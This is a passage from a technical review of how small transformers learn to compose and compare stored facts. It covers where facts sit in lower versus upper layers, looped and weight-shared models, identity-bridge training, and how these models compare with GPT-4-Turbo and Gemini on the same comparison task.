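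The added examples contained no two-hop queries, so Zhang and colleagues are right that the procedure leaks no two-hop supervision. But they closely resemble the second half of an IO query. When the model processes (Ada, boss, teacher), layer 6 receives a hidden form of Ben at one position and a hidden form of "teacher" at the next, as it does in the added examples. The training therefore gives the upper layers the practice that the original data lacked. Its success is good evidence that the upper layers were the only obstacle, since the model could use the new facts with a first hop it had learned earlier.

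Ye and colleagues concluded that a model has to see a fact as the second hop of an actual query during training. This experiment also narrows that condition, because practice with the fact in the upper layers was enough, without a complete query containing a head entity and a first relation.

Zhang and colleagues also tried feeding the upper layers the input vectors of the tokens "Ben" and "teacher" instead of their hidden forms. After each pass through the normal training data, they fed layer 5 the input vectors for every atomic fact, ID and OOD, and trained layers 5 to 8 to predict the answer. In another version, they removed atomic facts from the normal training data and trained layers 1 to 4 and layers 5 to 8 separately on all of them.

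| Training | OI queries | IO queries | OO queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Over 80% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Standard, plus atomic facts as input vectors for layers 5 to 8 | About 6% | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| Two-hop queries, plus atomic facts for layers 1 to 4 and 5 to 8 separately | 25% | High | 15% |

The IO column gives the strongest evidence about the second hop in these experiments. With the OOD facts in the upper layers, the model answered nearly all IO queries correctly, up from almost none.

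The low OO scores have a different cause. Both versions damaged the model's ability to use an OOD fact as the first hop, and an OO query uses OOD facts in both hops. If errors in the two hops were independent, accuracy on OO queries would be roughly the product of accuracy on OI and IO queries. That product is about 6% for the first version and a little under 25% for the second, somewhat more than the 4% and 15% that Zhang and colleagues measured. Most of the remaining OO failure therefore seems to come from the first hop.

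### Whether the two explanations are rivals

Wang and colleagues argue that the upper layers don't contain the fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that, in atomic training, the upper layers learn only to pass on a finished answer. These are largely the same claim, since Zhang and colleagues describe what happens during training and Wang and colleagues describe the result. If the upper layers only have to pass on "Dev" during atomic training, they don't need to store the link from Ben and "teacher" to Dev, so the link is missing when an IO query requires it.

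He et al. already treat the explanations of Wang et al. and Zhang et al. as one. They write that the deeper layers have not learned to use the hidden representation of the bridge as input for another lookup. This wording is closer to Zhang et al.'s, but they credit the idea to Wang et al.

The two accounts would differ if Zhang and colleagues meant that the upper layers lack the general ability to look up a fact from a hidden state. Their wording sometimes suggests this, as when they contrast layers that map with layers that reason. But the same layers do look up facts from hidden states whenever the model answers an II or OI query. They lack the particular OOD fact. The experiment that trained layers 6 to 8 can't separate these possibilities, because it gave those layers every OOD fact and practice at the lookup at the same time. A better test would train the upper layers on half of the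 OOD facts and check the other half. The untrained half should improve too if the general ability were missing, but not if only the facts were.

Evidence close to this test favors the missing-facts explanation. In Ye and colleagues' ablation, the model handled other second hops normally but failed on the withheld facts, so its ability to do second hops did not make up for the missing practice with those facts. Venuto and Venuto repaired the second hop by presenting atomic facts in an additional format. When they used this format for only some of the OOD facts, the model generalized partially on their small graph but recovered no OOD generalization on the full-size graph. Neither result suggests that practice with some facts lets the model use the rest in the second hop.

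### Location and form

Zhang and colleagues add a condition that the storage argument leaves out, which is that a fact in the upper layers helps only if the bridge's hidden form can trigger it. A model could hold (Ben, teacher, Dev) in layer 7 and still fail if that copy responded only to the form Ben has when his name is an input token.

The two forms of the bridge entity can be very different. In their standard model, Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge state S[5, r1] with the state after layer 1 at the bridge's own token in the matching atomic fact. The average cosine similarity was −0.003, so by this measure the two states have essentially nothing in common. If the bridge state were sent back to this model's lower layers, it might not retrieve the copy of the fact stored there.

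*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports an experiment on a model trained only on single facts. The researchers ran the model on a first hop, such as (Ada, boss), whose answer is Ben. They took the hidden state at the relation from various layers and inserted it in place of "Ben" in (Ben, teacher). The model had learned the second fact, and the inserted state came from a correct first hop, but the model failed completely to produce the answer. Its training had never required the state that outputs "Ben" to resemble the state that "Ben" produces as an input, so the inserted state did not trigger the stored fact.

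Balesni, Korbak and Evans used a much larger model, Llama 3 8B, to test directly how the location of stored facts affects composition. They fine-tuned it on invented facts in stages, training only layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions about some of the people and repeated the whole sequence once. On two-hop questions about the other people, the model's loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so storing first-hop facts in earlier layers than second-hop facts was not enough in this case.

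One possible explanation is that the later layers learned the second-hop facts from ordinary questions that named the bridge, so they may never have learned to find those facts from the bridge's hidden form. The experiment's staged training could also have contributed, because it made the model worse at answering questions about single facts, and its last stage updated all layers, which could have moved some facts.

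In the small models, the upper layers learn a second-hop fact from two-hop queries, where the bridge is available only in hidden form. They therefore normally store the fact in the right place and connect it to the right form at the same time. This is why Wang and colleagues could explain their results by storage location alone.

Venuto and Venuto's result is harder to reconcile with the storage argument. They put a placeholder token in front of the atomic fact so that its relation appears in third position, as r2 does in a two-hop query. "Ben" is still an input token, so the lower layers should be able to retrieve Dev as before, and the model could still fit the fact without a copy in the upper layers. Strictly read, the argument implies that the change should make no difference. Yet the model learned to compose OOD facts when all atomic facts, ID and OOD, also appeared in the new format,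 but not when only the OOD facts did.

Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the ID facts connect the new format with the two-hop queries, so that the model processes both in the same way and then does the same for OOD facts. The model already uses layers 6 to 8 to retrieve the ID facts in two-hop queries, so it might begin to answer the placeholder queries through these layers too. It would then also process the OOD facts in these layers and learn them there. When no ID fact appears in the new format, the model has no such connection and can keep using the lower layers.

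If this is right, the claim that a fact enters the upper layers only after serving as a second hop is too strict. It fits the original training data, but other data can also lead the model to store a fact there if they make the model send the fact through the layers that perform the second lookup.

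## Why comparison succeeds on the same kind of facts

The composition model can't use an OOD fact as a second hop because it needs the fact in its upper layers but has stored it only in its lower ones. The comparison model also trains on OOD facts only in isolation and seems to store them only in its lower layers. It still answers questions about them correctly because comparison only requires looking up facts in those layers.

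### One query through the comparison circuit

The three tokens in the query (age, Liam, Emma) are an attribute a and two entities, e1 and e2. Liam is 13 and Emma is 15, so the answer is "younger". Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find how the grokked model reaches this answer.

The lower layers retrieve 13 at the position of "Liam" and 15 at the position of "Emma". Both positions can read "age" because it comes first in the query, and neither lookup depends on the result of the other.

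The word "age" comes before both names, so its position can't hold any information about Liam or Emma. But the attribute alone limits the answer to "younger", "contemporary" or "older", and the model prepares those three labels at that position. For height, it would prepare a different set.

The upper layers then bring Liam's value to Emma's position, compare the two values and select one of the three labels.

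| State | What it encodes in the example |
|---|---|
| S[5, e1] | 13 |
| S[5, e2] | 15 |
| S[7, a] | younger, contemporary, older |
| S[8, e2] | younger |

Wang and colleagues call this a parallel circuit and compare it to earlier findings that transformers can learn parallel shortcuts for problems people would normally solve step by step.

### Evidence for parallel lookup

Patching shows that the influence of S[5, e1] and S[7, a] on the answer grew considerably during grokking. As in composition, this suggests that the model went from recalling memorized answers to computing them from the two values.

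Patching also shows that the lookups are independent. After grokking, S[5, e2] doesn't depend on the first entity, so it still holds Emma's age, 15, when Liam is replaced with someone else. If the model fetched Liam's age first and used it to process Emma, replacing him should change this state.

Over the same period, the two ages gradually became easier to read with the logit lens at S[5, e1] and S[5, e2]. The three labels were readable at S[7, a] throughout, which makes sense because even a model that memorizes its answers benefits from narrowing them down to three words.

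In composition, the bridge is readable from the start of grokking because a two-hop query begins with the same two tokens as an atomic fact. A comparison instead begins with "age, Liam", while the atomic fact begins with "Liam, age". No training example requires the model to output 13 directly after "age, Liam", so training doesn't push the model to represent the value there until it uses the value in comparisons.

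The evidence for this circuit has the same weaknesses as the evidence for the composition circuit, since patching detects only changes in the top token. The circuit also comes from a model trained to predict only the last token of each example. Zhang and Chen caution that findings from such training may not hold for models trained to predict every token, as language models are. In a comparison, the position of "age" would then have to predict a person's name, so it could no longer encode only the labels. The model might still encode them there as well, but there seems to be no published test of the comparison task under this kind of training.

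### OOD accuracy in three studies

At φ = 7.2, Wang and colleagues' model learned to compare OOD facts through grokking, as it did with ID facts. They also trained models at φ = 3.6, 9.0 and 12.6 and found that generalization came sooner at higher ratios. They present these results as curves, while two later studies with different data give numerical results.

| Study | Data | Comparison on OOD facts | Composition on OOD facts |
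|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random facts | Succeeds | 0% |
| *The Kinetics of Reasoning* | Random facts | 91% and 86% | 0% |
| *Grokking in the Wild* | Facts based on Wikipedia | 96% | 7% |

The test in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* is harder in one respect, because an OOD person never appears in a training comparison on any attribute. The model also has to name the person with the highest or lowest value instead of choosing a label, and its two scores come from queries of different sizes. The model's success shows that a model can compare a person without having compared them on other attributes in training. A Mamba model, which has a different architecture, failed to generalize on this task even when it wrote out the values first, so the result may depend on the transformer architecture.

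*Grokking in the Wild* tests comparison by asking whether two places are in the same country. The model only has to check whether two values match, not which is greater, and a guess is right about half the time if the two answers are equally common. The 96% on comparison is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the 7% on composition. It is also the best of three runs, though the runs differed by only one or two points. Out-of-distribution gains were modest with full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short triples.

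### A rule instead of a list of facts

A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so the model can use one copy of the facts in its lower layers for both Liam's and Emma's positions at the same time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the comparison model stores its atomic facts only in those layers. The two lookups in composition can't share a copy this way because they happen in different layers.

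The upper layers also have to learn something different in the comparison task, a rule that covers 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of values. At φ = 7.2, the training data contains 129,600 comparisons, an average of 324 per pair. Even if the model learned the rule separately for each of the 20 attributes, it would see each combination of attribute and value pair about 16 times, or about 8 times at φ = 3.6.

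The rule is about ages, not Liam or Emma in particular, so once the model has learned from ID facts that 13 is less than 15, it can apply this to any two people whose ages it can retrieve.

In composition, the upper layers need a separate entry for every second-hop fact, so practice with ID facts doesn't supply the missing OOD entries.

Generalizing also has a larger efficiency advantage over memorizing in comparison than in composition. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorized everything would store 20,000 atomic facts and 129,600 comparisons, about 7.5 times as many items as the atomic facts alone. The corresponding ratio for composition is 4.0, because its generalizing circuit needs a second copy of most facts. The generalizing circuit for comparison needs only the atomic facts and the 400-pair rule, which stays the same size however many people there are.

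Storage location doesn't fully explain why comparison succeeds. The model learns each OOD fact with the name first, as in "Liam, age", but has to retrieve it when the attribute comes first. It could have stored two copies of each ID fact in the lower layers, one for each order. OOD facts would then be available only with the name first, and comparisons between them would fail.

The model's success on OOD facts shows that it can use what it learned in one token order when the tokens arrive in the other. This may be because attention adds information from the earlier token to the later one, so the MLP receives a mixture of "Liam" and "age" in either order. Weight decay would also favor storing one copy of each fact over two. Composition was less flexible, since Venuto and Venuto had to present the atomic facts in an additional format before a standard model could use OOD facts as second hops.

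### Where the comparison rule should fail

This account predicts that comparison should fail if the upper layers were never trained to compare one of the values. Suppose the training data includes (Liam, age, 13) but leaves out every comparison involving 13, for any person and any attribute. The lower layers should still retrieve 13, but the upper layers would have no basis for ordering it, because 13 is an arbitrary symbol to the model and nothing in the data would place it between 12 and 14.

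A failure here would match the one in composition, where the upper layers lack something they never had to learn, but it would be weak evidence about transformers because no other method could work out the missing order either. A better test would include enough data to derive the order. For example, the data could compare 13 with 12 and 14 but never with 15, or include 13 in comparisons of height but never of age. Success on the first version would show that the model had learned an ordering rather than a table of 400 separate results. No one appears to have published any of these tests.

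The closest evidence comes from *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025). Geerts, Liu and colleagues gave seven images a fixed ranking and trained a two-layer transformer only on neighboring pairs. The model also ordered pairs it had never seen together, more accurately when the images were further apart in the ranking. Internally, it arranged the pairs along a line according to how far apart the two images were in the ranking. This suggests that transformers can learn an ordering from a few of its pairs, though this model had no separate facts to look up first.

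Sorting is harder than comparison, but it also allows parallel lookup, since a model can fetch all the values at once. When the model in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* had to sort OOD people without writing out their values, it scored 18% for three people and 4% for four. The score includes partial credit for each name in the right place. A random ordering of three names would score 33% on average, so the model must have made errors other than mixing up the order, perhaps by producing names that were not in the query.

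The sorting data uses about 100 values instead of 20. Three values can then form about a million ordered combinations, but the training set has only 252,000 queries, so the model could not have learned the results as a table. But when it wrote out the values before sorting, it scored 92% and 83% on the same two tasks. This amount of data was therefore enough to learn the sorting rule, and the failure must also come from retrieving and ranking the values in a single pass. Parallel lookup makes OOD success possible but isn't enough to ensure it.

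Comparison can also fail in language models that have stored the necessary facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models recalled attributes very well but struggled to compare them unless they used chain of thought during both training and inference. Those models had to apply facts from pretraining to a new kind of question. Wang and colleagues' model may have done better because it trained on facts and comparisons together, or because it trained for much longer than it needed to fit them.

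### When some ages are never stated

Wang and colleagues also made a harder version of the comparison task by removing the atomic facts they call OOD from training entirely. The training data instead includes comparisons between the people in those facts and people whose values are given.

Suppose that the data never gives Nora's age or Theo's. It states that Jack is 11, Liam is 13, Emma is 15 and Ava is 16, and it includes these comparisons:

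- Nora is older than Jack.
- Nora is younger than Liam.
- Theo is older than Emma.
- Theo is the same age as Ava.

Ages are whole numbers here, so Nora must be 12. Theo is the same age as Ava, so he must be 16. The query (age, Nora, Theo) then becomes an ordinary comparison of 12 and 16.

One can also answer without working out either age. Nora is younger than Liam, Liam is younger than Emma, and Emma is younger than Theo, so Nora is younger than Theo. Wang and colleagues designed the test around chains of this kind. They kept only queries where the shortest chain between the two people of unknown age runs through two people of known age, here Liam and Emma. They also balanced the three possible answers, so chance accuracy is 33.3%.

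The training set contains 18,000 atomic facts, 437,000 comparisons between people whose values it states, and 108,000 comparisons between one such person and one whose value is missing. These 108,000 are a random 3% of the possible comparisons of that kind. With 2,000 missing values, about 54 comparisons constrain each one.

This is usually more than enough to determine a missing value. If the comparisons are a random sample and the 20 values are equally common, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the 54 people shares the missing value, and a single "same age" comparison identifies it. In most of the remaining cases, the comparisons include people one step above and one step below it, as with Nora. By this estimate, the data determines about 99% of the missing values.

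The grokked model answered 99.3% of the test queries correctly. It used the same circuit as in the standard task, with the two values at S[5, e1] and S[5, e2]. Wang and colleagues also queried it for the missing values in the format of an atomic fact, and it gave most of them correctly. The accuracy of these answers rose gradually during grokking, though the training data included no queries for them.

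Efficiency may explain why comparison succeeds. Memorizing the training data means storing 563,000 items, but a model can reproduce all of them with only 20,000 values and the comparison rule. One value for Nora's age replaces about 54 stored comparisons and also gives the right answer for comparisons that were not in the data. Geerts and colleagues similarly explain their ranking model's behavior by noting that giving each item a single score is simpler than memorizing the pairs and automatically makes the comparisons consistent.

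### The same queries with the facts in the prompt

Wang and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Pro, two leading language models in 2024. These models had not been trained on the facts, so the researchers included the facts in the prompt. They wrote each one as a simple sentence about someone's age, using randomly generated names, and shuffled the sentences.

In one version, the prompt contained every fact about the attribute, 28,200 on average. In the other, it contained only the roughly 5,400 facts within two steps of the two people in the question, which were enough to answer it. GPT-4-Turbo could take only the shorter prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

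| System | Where the facts were | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Prompt, selected facts | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Prompt, all facts | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Prompt, selected facts | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Grokked transformer | Weights | 99.3 | Not applicable |

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests that the test had 150 questions. The grokked model would then have made one mistake. Gemini's best result, 37.3%, would be only about one standard error above chance.

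The very low scores with written reasoning have a different cause from the others. Gemini concluded that the answer could not be determined in 70.7% of cases with all the facts and 58.7% with the selected ones. Wang and colleagues counted these answers as wrong because the facts do determine the answer. When Gemini gave one of the three labels, it was right about 39% of the time with all the facts and 29% with the selected ones, again close to chance. Most of the reasoning behind the correct answers was also faulty, with logical errors or statements that didn't follow from the facts.

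The task has a large search space. Wang and colleagues say that each connecting person, such as Liam or Emma in the example, appears in more than 900 facts, but by their own counts this is true only across all 20 attributes. For a single attribute, which is all the language models had to read at one time, the average is about 55. This fits the size of the shorter prompt, since about 108 connected people with 55 facts each come to a little under 6,000 facts before removing duplicates.

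### What the contrast leaves open

Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence for the power of parametric memory. The grokked model had reduced a large collection of comparisons to a much smaller set of values, which let it answer almost perfectly without writing out any steps.

The grokked transformer and the language models differ in more than where the facts were stored. The small transformer trained at length on hundreds of thousands of solved comparisons in the same format as the test, while the language models had to infer the task from a prompt and answer at once. A fairer experiment would train the small transformer to answer from facts in its input, or fine-tune the language models on the same facts. Changing the facts would also require more training for the grokked model but only a new prompt for a language model.

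The task also doesn't require a long search. A short program could read the facts once, record the known ages, and then use each comparison to narrow the range for each unknown age. Wang and colleagues did not let the language models write and run code, so the models' scores measure what they could do by reading and reasoning alone.

Geerts and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because they also trained small transformers to read a ranking from the input. Each example had a new random ranking, and the input listed all the neighboring pairs. These models learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They did not learn to order non-neighboring pairs, except when one of the items was at the end of the ranking. Models did learn to order these pairs when training included queries about such pairs, or when the models had first trained on linear regression problems.

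A transformer can therefore combine facts given in the prompt, but training doesn't lead it to do so as readily as it does with facts stored in its weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers tended to generalize by rules from facts in their weights and by similarity to examples from facts in the prompt. Both results support Wang and colleagues' view that weights are better suited to integrating facts, but neither comes close to explaining a gap of more than 60 percentage points, because the language models Wang and colleagues tested had no training on the task.

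The language model scores also date from 2024. Venuto and Venuto still cited the experiment in October 2026 as evidence that stored knowledge can succeed where chain of thought struggles, but no one appears to have rerun it with models from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unknown whether newer models, which write much longer reasoning before they answer, still perform at chance.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports the nearest later experiment, which uses a different task. It tested o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on arithmetic problems with 400 to 6,500 facts in the prompt. A typical fact is that Tom's number plus Amy's number equals Bob's number, and the unknown number is three additions away from the known ones. Both language models scored lower than a small, specially designed model trained on the facts, and their accuracy fell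 more steeply as the problems grew. The scores are imprecise because there were only 20 problems of each size.

Standard transformers trained on the same facts failed consistently. After working out a sum, the model has to attach the result to a name before using it in the next step, and ordinary training did not teach it to do this. So storing facts in the weights does not guarantee an advantage over putting them in the prompt.

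Wang and Sun also looked at ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. In seven, the model guessed without thoroughly checking the guess against the facts, in two it used facts that were not in the prompt, and in one it copied something incorrectly. None was a calculation error. The earlier Gemini, by contrast, most often concluded that the question had no answer.

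## Changes to the model or its training that repair the second hop

In composition, the upper layers have no copy of an OOD fact to use in the second hop. Researchers have tried to fix this by letting the second hop use the facts in the lower layers, and by changing the training so that the model learns to find OOD facts in the second hop too.

### One copy of each fact, used twice

The most direct change is to give layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The eight-layer model then runs the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first run into the second. Whatever these layers learn about a fact is available in both runs.

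A standard model can't answer the IO query (Ada, boss, teacher). In a looped model, the four layers retrieve Ben at the position of "boss" in the first run. In the second run, the same layers receive a hidden state for Ben at that position and one for "teacher" at the next. This is close to their input for the atomic fact (Ben, teacher), which they can complete. If they process the hidden state for Ben like the word "Ben", they will retrieve Dev, even though no training query used this fact as a second hop.

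Wang and colleagues tested this on their usual graph with φ = 12.6. OOD accuracy stayed at zero in all their standard composition models. It rose in the looped model, but much more slowly than accuracy on II queries. They also suggested, but did not test, giving transformers a separate memory that layers can share.

### Why OOD facts become usable so late

Weight sharing makes the fact available in the second run, but the model still has to recognize the bridge. The layers learned (Ben, teacher, Dev) from the input vector of the word "Ben", but in the second run they receive a hidden state. The architecture doesn't force these two vectors to be similar, which is why the looped model of Fu and colleagues could identify the bridge and still fail on most OOD queries.

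Training on II queries doesn't require the two forms to match either. Every ID fact can appear in training both as an atomic fact and as a second hop, so the shared layers can learn it twice, once for the word "Ben" and once for the hidden state. Such a model would answer new II queries but fail on IO and OO queries. It would store most facts twice, so by the efficiency argument, weight decay should slowly favor a model that uses one form of Ben for both purposes. The model could use OOD facts as second hops once the two forms merge. This is an inference, but it would explain why OOD accuracy rises so late.

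Zhang and colleagues compared hidden states in two-hop queries with the matching states in the atomic fact for the second hop. The average cosine similarities in the table support the idea that the two forms become similar.

| States compared | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge: S[4, r1] and the input vector of b | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Second relation: S[4, r2] and the input vector of r2 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
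| Bridge: S[5, r1] and the state after layer 1 at b | −0.003 | 0.81 |
| Second relation: S[5, r2] and the state after layer 1 at r2 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In the looped model, layer 5 is layer 1 run a second time. After this layer, the states in the two-hop query closely resemble those in the atomic fact. They are less alike just before it, and the second relation resembles its input vector less than in the standard model. The first pass through the layers therefore doesn't reproduce the input vectors exactly, and the shared layer seems to produce part of the resemblance between the two forms.

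Zhang and colleagues found strong similarity after layer 5 whether the second hop was an ID or an OOD fact. But the first hop was an ID fact in both cases, so these measurements don't cover the bridge states that OO queries depend on.

### How well the looped model answers

Zhang and colleagues tested two looped models, one GPT-style and one based on Meta's Llama. They used the synthetic graph and natural-language examples built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real-world facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the product of the OI and IO accuracies, which is the OO accuracy expected if errors in the two hops were independent.

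| Looped model | Data | II | OI | IO | OO | Expected OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | Synthetic | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 | 94 |
| Llama-style | Synthetic | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 | 82 |
| GPT-style | Wikidata5M | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama-style | Wikidata5M | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 | 73 |

The standard model got almost no IO or OO queries right, so this is a large improvement, but OO accuracy is 10 to 28 points lower than expected in every row. This may be because an OO query combines an imperfect bridge state with a fact that the model can retrieve only from a very good one. The shared layers have already been trained on the second hop of an OI query with hidden forms of the bridge, so they may still work when the state is slightly off. They learned OOD second hops only from the word itself.

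The figures in the first row conflict with an appendix to the same paper, which gives the shared-weight model 80% on OI queries and 60% on OO queries. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the number of layers is a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues also trained looped models with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, each sharing weights between its lower and upper halves. The four-layer model was unstable and reached only about 10% on OO queries, while deeper models learned faster and generalized better. They write that adding layers removed the limit they had seen in their main looped experiment. The appendix's lower figures therefore probably come from the eight-layer model, and the first row's higher figures from a deeper one. If so, 60% is the fairer OO figure to compare with the standard eight-layer model.

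The main looped run took 1.2 million steps and 87 hours, compared with 3.5 million steps and 263 hours for the standard model, so looping didn't make training slower.

The Wikidata5M results are harder to interpret. Real collections of facts usually allow too few inferences per fact for this kind of learning, so Zhang and colleagues selected a dense part of the graph. They took the 100 people with the best combination of incoming and outgoing links and added all their neighbors and the links among them. The resulting graph has 14,995 entities but only 16,184 facts, about one per entity, compared with 20 in the synthetic graph. Most queries therefore probably pass through a few well-connected bridges, which gives the model far more practice with each one.

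Zhang and colleagues also ensured that no single answer accounted for more than 20% of the queries for any pair of relations, so a model that ignored the head entity and always gave the most common answer could be right up to about a fifth of the time. The OO scores of 62% and 66% are well above this level, but they give no scores for a standard model on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from looping.

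### Running the layers more often

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* tests how the number of loops affects learning by training a four-layer model on the synthetic graph with φ = 7.2 and running its layers once, twice, four times or eight times. With one loop, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to answer OO queries. It had some success with two loops, and more loops made learning faster. The model converged after about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops and about 2,000 with four. Each training step takes about twice as much computation with four loops as with two, but the four-loop model still learned in fewer hours.

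The four-loop model learned in three stages. It fitted the training data within about 100 passes, then learned to answer new II queries, and improved on OO queries only after II accuracy was nearly perfect. The paper puts this last stage at around 10,000 passes, which doesn't quite match the 2,000 it gives for convergence. Either figure is at least 20 times the number of passes needed to fit the training data.

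The researchers used the logit lens to read the hidden states of a model with two loops. In the first stage, they could read the answers to training queries but could not reliably read the bridge. The bridge became readable in the second stage, and the answers to OOD queries only in the third. A standard eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, went through only the first two stages.

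In this standard model, the bridge became readable on OOD queries only at layer 7 or later, while Wang and colleagues could read it at layer 5 in theirs. This leaves few layers for the second lookup, even if the upper layers have the fact, so the researchers describe the first hop as finishing too late. A looped model would also help with this, because it can run the same layers again.

However, late bridges can't be the main obstacle in every model. Zhang and colleagues repaired their standard model by training only layers 6 to 8 on the OOD facts, and its bridge states at layer 5 were already good enough. Before this repair, the model had learned most OI queries, so late bridges may be typical of models that have not reached that stage. The two studies also used different amounts of weight decay.

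### Chains longer than those in training

A looped model can run its layers more times when answering a question than it did in training, which could help with longer chains. A standard transformer needs the facts in another group of layers for each additional hop, while a looped model can reuse the same layers.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops also did well on chains of 80, but this result was weaker than it first seemed. Patching hidden states in a 60-hop example showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In an ordinary random graph, several people can have the same boss, so each hop can merge routes that started from different people. After dozens of hops, the starting point hardly matters, and a model can guess the answer from the last few relations.

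They then built a graph of 200 entities and 10 relations, with each relation one-to-one, so no two people have the same boss. For any chain of relations, the 200 starting points now lead to 200 different answers, so the model has to follow the whole chain.

The researchers trained each model on atomic facts and two-hop queries until it got 95% of held-out two-hop queries right. They then added three-hop queries, and kept adding longer ones in the same way until the model could no longer reach 95%. One model needed more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. This suggests that most of the training went into finding the rule.

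A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight learned up to 16, or about one hop for every two layers of computation. None of the models generalized to longer chains with the same number of loops as in training. With more loops at test time, the six-loop model handled chains of up to 17 hops and the eight-loop model up to 24. This worked only for models trained with more than four loops. Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers also learned longer chains than the four-layer one, but never went beyond the lengths in their training data.

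Part of this advantage came from the training data, since a model that learned longer chains also trained on them. When several models trained on the same chains of up to 12 hops, the six-loop model generalized to 14 hops and the eight-loop model to 19. A model whose number of loops varied at random between two and eight also reached 19. In the earlier experiment, where training continued for as long as the model kept learning, varying the number of loops gave the best results. This variation seems to help a model learn longer chains, while the largest number of loops in training determines how far beyond them it can generalize.

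The chains in these experiments contain only ID facts, so success shows that a model can apply the rule repeatedly but doesn't show whether it can apply the rule to OOD facts. The evidence for OOD facts is the three-stage result, which covers only two hops.

### Overthinking

Running the layers too many times makes a looped model worse, a problem known as overthinking. The margin between the right answer's score and that of its strongest competitor grew with each loop up to a peak, then shrank as the loops continued, whatever the length of the chain. The peak was lower for longer chains, so these have less room for error. The model trained with a random number of loops gained nothing from running more than about 15 loops on longer chains, although its margin shrank more slowly than those of the other models.

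A likely reason is that a model must learn to keep its answer unchanged through further loops. Training with a fixed number of loops doesn't penalize changes to the answer after the last one, whereas training with a random number forces the model to have the answer at different points and keep it. Earlier work on other tasks reduced overthinking by feeding the original input into every loop, but this did not solve the problem here.

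A stopping rule worked better. It ends the computation when the output probabilities barely change from one loop to the next and the model is fairly sure of its answer. Checking only for change often stopped the model too early, because its output could be stable while it was still uncertain.

The results also depend on the model's starting weights. The researchers set some of them to zero, so that each loop initially passes its input on unchanged. They also trained the same five-loop model five times with the usual random starting weights. Extra loops didn't help in one run, helped without later making results worse in another, and helped at first but then made results worse in the other three. A looped architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee longer chains.

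### Teaching the upper layers without sharing weights

Weight sharing gives the upper layers every fact and also trains them to look facts up from input vectors. To test whether this training explains why weight sharing works, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on input vectors without sharing weights. This repaired IO queries, which suggests that it does, at least for the second hop.

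Since the extra training uses only input vectors, the lower layers must have learned to produce bridge states that work like those vectors. Zhang and colleagues likewise think the extra training forces the two forms to align.

But the extra training made the model much worse at OI queries. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of training interfere, because normal training on atomic facts teaches the upper layers to pass on a finished answer, while the extra training teaches them to look it up. Training each half separately on the atomic facts, instead of training normally on them, roughly quadrupled OI and OO accuracy. This supports their explanation, but both accuracies stayed far below the 80% and 60% that the same appendix gives for the shared-weight model.

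Something else about weight sharing must therefore help. When the two halves train separately on atomic facts, only II queries pass through the whole network, so the upper layers never receive a state that the lower layers produced from an OOD fact. In the looped model, the state for (Eli, boss) enters the second run every time the model trains on that fact. This may explain why OOD facts work as first hops, though no experiment has tested it.

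### Teaching the model that a bridge is the same as its name

One can train the model to connect the two forms of a bridge instead of waiting for them to merge. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* does this with training examples in which the input and the answer are the same entity name, so that given "Ben", the model has to answer "Ben".

The researchers tested these identity examples on simplified data with no two-hop training queries. Heads, bridges and tails came from separate groups of entities, and there was only one second relation. When there was also only one first relation, standard models based on the designs of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop queries correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine. When the researchers corrupted or removed some of the identity examples, accuracy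 closely matched the share left intact, which suggests that each bridge needs its own example.

They explain the success with a very simple model that has a row of scores for every input token, with one score for each possible answer. To answer a query, it adds the rows of all the tokens and picks the highest total. Suppose Ada's boss is Ben and Ben's teacher is Dev. The training data shapes the rows as follows:

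- Ada's row needs a high score for "Ben", because of the first fact.
- Ben's row needs a high score for "Dev", because of the second fact.
- Ben's row also needs a high score for "Ben", because of the identity example.

Training favors tables whose rows share a common structure. Since Ada's row and Ben's row both have a high score for "Ben", Ada's row also picks up some of the high score for "Dev" in Ben's row. The row for "teacher" raises the scores of all tails above those of the bridges, so the total for (Ada, boss, teacher) is highest for "Dev". Without the identity example, the two rows have nothing in common and the query fails. The proofs of both results cover the case with one first relation, and the proof that the query succeeds also assumes a large number of entities.

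This model gives the right answer without looking up Ben's teacher. It has linked Ada directly to Dev, which the researchers call a shortcut. The link is enough when each head leads to only one tail, but a head with several first relations leads to several tails, and the model then has to select the one that answers the query. The accuracy of both the simple model and the GPT-2-style model fell as the number of relations grew, so the researchers conclude that standard transformers probably use a similar shortcut.

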